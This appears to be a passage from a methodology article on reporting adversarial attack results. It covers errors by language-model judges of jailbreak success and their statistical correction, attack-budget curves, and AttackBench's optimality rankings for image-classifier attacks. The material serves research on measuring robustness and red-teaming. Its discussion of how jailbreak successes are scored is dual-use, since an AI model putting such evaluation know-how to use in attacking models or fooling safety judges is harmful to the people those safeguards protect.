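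Different models can grade the same text differently. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three models rate the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, with the intent of keeping the information the same, lowered the average rating by 0.44 points with Llama 2 as the judge and by 1.95 with Qwen3.

The grades may also add little in practice. Nguyen and colleagues reported both the average Qwen3 score and the share of requests that scored above 0.5 in their jailbreak tests. These two figures differ by at most 2.5 percentage points in 23 of the 24 combinations of jailbreak and model. Qwen3 must have scored nearly every request close to 0 or 1, so its grades were almost yes-or-no judgments.

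### Measuring the judge's errors

Before measuring a judge's errors, a researcher has to define what counts as a success. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because they were judging whether the model complied. Someone measuring real damage would count the same reply as a failed attack. The criterion may also need to vary with the kind of harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that harassment can do harm simply by being written, while instructions may have to be correct to do harm.

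Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and jailbreak. This requires people to label a sample of replies for each attack, ideally without knowing which attack produced them or what the judge decided. A second automatic judge can't replace these human labels, since judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

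The sample must include replies that the judge rejected. Without them, a researcher can remove false successes but cannot recover successes that the judge missed. Multiplying the measured rate by the share of passed replies that are truly harmful gives only TPR × α, which would be 45% and 38% for the two systems with a true rate of 50%.

With both kinds of error measured, the researcher can solve the earlier formula for α:

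α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models used as judges.

Here is the correction for attacks P and Q from above, each with one reply to each of 500 prompts and a separate sample of 200 replies labelled by people:

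| | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured rate | 54% | 46% |
| Labelled successes the judge recognised | 72 of 80 (0.90) | 76 of 100 (0.76) |
| Labelled failures the judge passed | 36 of 120 (0.30) | 16 of 100 (0.16) |
| Corrected rate | (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 40% | (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% |

The correction puts Q first, as it should, but it widens the margins of error, because the TPR and FPR are themselves estimates and dividing by 0.60 magnifies every error. If the replies are independent, each corrected rate has a 95% margin of about 12 points, up from about 4 before the correction. The margin on Q's 10-point lead is about 17 points, so the data no longer support a claim that P is better, but they don't establish that Q is.

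Pooling the labels from both attacks saves effort but again puts P and Q in the wrong order. The pooled TPR is 0.82 and the pooled FPR is 0.24, which give corrected rates of about 52% for P and 38% for Q. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shares one set of error rates in this way when it uses a model to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. It measures the model's errors on 164 pairs, applies the resulting error rates to 65,704 pairs, and calls part of the necessary assumption plausible but untested. Equal error rates are much harder to assume when comparing attacks.

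The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is very weak, with a small TPR − FPR, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. A judge that labels 58% of a sample correctly, when the sample has equal numbers of successes and failures, has a TPR − FPR of only 0.16. An error of one percentage point in the measured rate then becomes an error of about six points in the corrected rate.

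The formula applies to one reply per goal. For an any-of-50 rate, people would have to read all 50 replies for each goal in a sample and record whether any truly succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests a less laborious safeguard: collecting several passed replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of passed replies are truly harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, ten passed replies include at least one real success about 92% of the time. But a judge that misclassifies one reply to a prompt may well misclassify the next in the same way, so the true figure is probably lower.

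## What should be reported beside the success rate?

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate describes an attack at one perturbation budget and one query budget. The ranking of two attacks may reverse at other budgets. Plotting each attack's success rate over a range of budgets shows whether it does.

Dong and colleagues plot two curves for each attack. One shows the success rate against the perturbation budget ε, for a fixed number of queries or search steps. The other shows it against the number of queries or steps, for a fixed ε. If two attacks both reach a 100% success rate, but one needs 10 steps and the other 100, only the second curve shows the difference.

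Each curve still depends on the limit that is held fixed. Dong and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 queries for attacks with access to the model's probabilities, and a curve against ε might look quite different with only 1,000. A paper on a black-box attack should therefore include that curve for at least two query budgets.

### When the curves cross

If attack A's curve of success rate against budget lies above attack B's at every budget a reader might care about, the choice of budget doesn't affect which attack succeeds more often. If the curves cross, A succeeds more often only on one side of the crossing, so anyone claiming that A beats B has to state the range of budgets where it does.

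*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* compares BIM with MIA, a version of BIM that carries part of each step over into the next. On CIFAR-10 photographs, MIA has the higher success rate at small L2 distances, but BIM has the higher rate at distances beyond the point where the two are equal, near 100%. Two papers that measured success at different distances could therefore rank the attacks differently, even if both measured correctly.

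Two attacks can also look equal at one budget and far apart at another. Dong and colleagues ran FGSM and DIM, a multi-step attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, as transfer attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the classifier's accuracy was 72.9% under FGSM and 73.3% under DIM, a gap that could easily be chance with 10,000 images. But the median distance was 0.067 for FGSM and 0.052 for DIM, so DIM was clearly better at larger budgets. Reporting results only at the usual limit of 8/255 would have hidden this difference.

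When success curves cross, *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* proposes comparing the area under each curve over a stated range of distances. Dividing this area by the width of the range gives the average success rate over the range.

The choice of range can determine which attack ranks first, so researchers should base it on the intended use and fix it before looking at the curves. In the paper's example, someone attacking an intrusion detector has to keep the changes small if security staff are watching, but can make larger ones if nobody is.

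The paper also lets each attack use its best settings at each distance. This fairly represents a skilled attacker, but an attack with many settings has more chances to do well by luck, like the jailbreak with 50 versions in an earlier section.

### How AttackBench puts attacks on one scale

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, turns such curves into a ranking. It tests white-box attacks on image classifiers and allows each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both *forward passes*, which compute the model's output, and *backward passes*, which compute the gradient. An attack that uses one of each per step gets 1,000 steps.

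AttackBench enforces this limit by wrapping the model in a program that counts the passes, without editing the attacks' code. Once an image has used up its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, according to the extended version of the paper by Cinà and colleagues. The attack can then finish without crashing, but it makes no further progress.

The wrapper also records the closest misclassified image that the attack found at any point, even if the attack itself returns a different one.

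AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack at ten values of ε, because such an attack is not designed to find small changes. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes. AttackBench doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, then narrows the gap between them.

Each attack in either family now has one distance for each image on which it fooled the model. AttackBench uses these distances to draw a *security evaluation curve*, which plots the model's accuracy under attack against ε. The curve falls sooner for a stronger attack, so the area under it is smaller.

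Up to a budget ε₀, this area equals the average distance the attack needs to make the model mislabel an image, because the model labels each image correctly at every budget below that distance. The average covers all images, with failed attacks and distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀, and images the model already got wrong counted as 0.

Cinà and colleagues then build a reference curve by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any tested attack found. They set ε₀ to the budget at which the reference reduces accuracy to zero. The *local optimality* of an attack on one model is

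(clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the attack) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the reference)

An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ scores 0. The average score over several models is the *global optimality*, which determines the ranking.

### An example with four images

Suppose a model labels four images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 1, and two attacks need these distances to fool it:

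| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to ε₀ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 3.5 |

Without a limit, both attacks have a success rate of 100%. At ε = 4, the rates are 100% for A and 50% for B. A needs the smaller distance on every image, so its curve is the reference and ε₀ is 4. B's distances of 6 and 8 count as 4, which gives B an area of (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3.5. The local optimality is (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.5) = 1 for A and (4 − 3.5) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.33 for B.

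A quicker way to get the same result is to add up how far each distance falls below ε₀ and divide B's total by A's. The totals are 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 for A and 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2 for B.

The shortcut also shows that easy images carry the most weight and the hardest image carries none. A third attack that matched A on the first three images and failed on the fourth would still score 1, despite a success rate of 75%.

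### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the original authors' code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and a smaller selection on four ImageNet classifiers. (The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but its own breakdown adds up to 650.)

They ranked the attacks separately for four distances. L0 counts the changed values, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 and L∞ are the distances used so far. These attacks had the highest global optimality:

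| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L∞ | APGDt, 97.6% | APGDt, 99.2% |

No attack reached 100%, so on some images even the best one missed a smaller change that another attack found. APGD and APGDt are fixed-budget attacks, but they rank at or near the top for finding small changes. The success rate at one ε, which is the main figure usually reported for them, could not have shown this ranking.

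The L0 results on ImageNet show how little the success rate can reveal. Here it has no distance limit, and the passes are forward and backward passes combined:

| Attack | Success rate | Optimality | Passes | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ-zero | 100% | 99.8% | 1,998 | 345.2 s |
| FMN | 100% | 87.5% | 2,000 | 358.8 s |
| VFGA | 63.6% | 71.2% | 972 | 76.4 s |
| PDPGD | 100% | 53.6% | 1,966 | 345.1 s |
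| PGD-L0 | 100% | 39.2% | 1,806 | 1,680.1 s |

Four of the attacks always succeed, but their optimality ranges from 39.2% to 99.8%. VFGA fails on more than a third of the images and would rank last by success rate, but it has a higher optimality than PDPGD and PGD-L0, presumably because it changes the images much less when it succeeds.

In the most extreme case in the extended version's tables, an L∞ version of the Carlini and Wagner attack from the AdvLib library has a success rate of 100% but an optimality of 0.6% on one robust CIFAR-10 classifier. The same code has an optimality of 94.9% on another robust classifier.

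Implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in optimality. For L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD's original code has an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library has about 26%. ART's version starts each search from five random points instead of one, so it uses up its passes before it can try smaller budgets. Their success rates were 100% and 98.8%, so a paper that reported only success rates would have given almost no sign of the problem.

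A reimplementation of an attack can outperform the original code. For L∞ attacks on ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD has an optimality of 97.0%, compared with 39.1% for the original. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions use different loss functions by default. A paper that uses APGD should therefore report which implementation and loss function it used.

These scores describe the default settings under a limit of 2,000 passes. ART's five starting points might well help with a limit of 20,000.

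Some entries in the detailed tables are hard to explain. For L1 on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the TorchAttacks version of the FAB attack has a success rate of 5% and an optimality of 61%. The original code, using the same number of passes, has a success rate of 94% and an optimality of 83%. AttackBench's result files contain both the distance of the image an attack returned and the best distance it found, so the success rates and optimality scores may come from different records.

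### Testing the measure

Local optimality compares an attack only with the others in the pool, so the true smallest distances may be lower than those the attacks found. If B were the only attack in the example above, it would score 1. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which ranked attacks by their distance from a similar combined curve, acknowledges that its optimum is relative to the attacks considered.

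A new attack can even reverse the order of two old ones. Here are three invented attacks on three images, with scores calculated before and after R joins the pool:

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Score without R | Score with R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 5 | | 0 |

P and Q found the same images as before, but adding R lowers ε₀ from 10 to 5, which limits the comparison to small distances, where P does better. With dozens of attacks and thousands of images, adding one attack would rarely change the comparison this much, but it could still erase a small lead in the ranking.

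R scores 0 even though it is the best attack on the third image. Someone measuring the model's robustness would want to run R, because it finds an error at half the distance that P and Q need. Scionis and colleagues look for useful combinations of attacks by dividing a fixed total of queries among several of them, so that the combined result comes as close as possible to that of running the whole pool.

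AttackBench treats its whole pool of attacks as an upper bound that is out of reach in practice. For L2 on CIFAR-10, the pool had 42 implementations, which together could use up to 84,000 passes per image. An attack that scores 93% against that pool with 2,000 passes is therefore doing well.

The hardest image can also distort the scores, because it sets ε₀. Suppose the example with A and B had a fifth image on which both attacks needed a distance of 40. B's score would rise from 0.33 to 0.93, although B would still need twice the distance A needs on the other four images. Reporting ε₀ and the curves beside the score would let readers notice this.

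Averaging over models can hide a failure on one of them. For L∞, AdvLib's version of FAB has an optimality of 96.6% to 98.4% on four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.6% on the fifth, whose defence makes gradients misleading. The average is about 78%, which is far from the value for any of the five. The success rate doesn't reveal the failure either, since it was at least 99.9% on all five.

The ranking also depends on the chosen distance. *Evaluating the Evaluators* lists PDPGD among four attacks that consistently outperform the rest, but on CIFAR-10 its optimality is 93.2% for L1 and 39.3% for L0. People may still notice the change made by an attack that scores high on any of the paper's four distances.

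AttackBench does not cover black-box attacks, text classifiers or language models. For jailbreaks, researchers could perhaps replace the distance with the number of attempts until the first success, and compare the areas under those curves. They would need a very reliable judge, because the reference uses the best result from any attack in the pool. If the judge wrongly counted one attack's first attempt at a prompt as a success, every other attack would look worse on that prompt.

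### When one attack beats another outright

One attack *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every reported measure and better on at least one. The dominant attack is at least as good a choice however a reader weights the measures.

In the ImageNet table for L0, σ-zero dominates FMN: it has the same success rate and a higher optimality, and it uses slightly fewer passes and slightly less time. It does not dominate VFGA, which is more than four times as fast and uses about half as many passes. Someone with many images and little time might reasonably choose VFGA despite its failures.

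This definition of dominance can be too strict. σ-zero's optimality is 46 points higher than PDPGD's, but σ-zero does not dominate PDPGD because PDPGD finished 0.1 seconds sooner and used 32 fewer passes. Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference has to be to matter, and check that the differences they measure are larger than chance would explain.

A new attack can also appear to dominate its rivals if a paper leaves out the one measure on which it does worse. When success rate, distance and resource use were all reported, DAEGEN dominated the other tool in only four of its nine comparisons.

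When neither attack dominates, the choice depends on the purpose. For L1 on ImageNet, APGD and PDPGD both always succeed, with optimality of 98.0% and 97.3%. APGD used about a third fewer passes but took more than three times as long. Most users would probably not find 0.7 points of optimality worth the extra time, but a researcher who needs the tightest possible estimate of a model's robustness might.

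### A reporting list

| Item | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | What counts as a success, and what access to the model the attacker has |
| Inputs | How many there are, how the researcher chose them, and how many succeed without an attack |
| Limits | The type of distance, the perturbation budget and the query budget |
| Attempts | How many each input gets, and whether one success is enough |
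| Judge | The rule, person or model that decides, with its error rates for each attack |
| Interval | The margin of error, and a paired test if the attacks share inputs |
| Distance | The curve of success against ε, or the median with failures counted as infinite |
| Cost | Queries and time, including those spent on failures and preparation |

Papers should report the actual values of the limits, not just a code like the threat vector. AttackBench's results are a good reason to name the library, version and settings too. Publishing the distance for every input would let readers draw the curves themselves.

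A tester looking for failures should care most about the attack's goal, the judge and the resources used per success. A judge that counts harmless outputs as successes wastes the tester's time, and a tool that uses fewer resources per input can try more inputs. The exact distance between the original and altered inputs matters less, as long as the altered input is still a valid test. A narrow margin of error also matters little if the tester mainly wants a list of failures to fix.

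The perturbation limits, the inputs tested and the perturbation distances matter most to a researcher measuring robustness. The researcher needs the full curve of success rate against perturbation limit, and should combine several attacks, keeping the smallest distance found for each input. Using fewer queries helps, but finding the errors that exist matters more.

An analyst of real attackers needs to know the attack's goal, the number of attempts, the cost and the consequences of being detected. These should match what an attacker could do in practice, given limits such as how many queries a service allows before it blocks an account. The distance between the original and altered inputs matters only if someone would notice the change or if it would stop the input from working. A two-point difference in success rate matters little to this analyst if nobody knows whether attackers will get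 10 attempts or 10,000.
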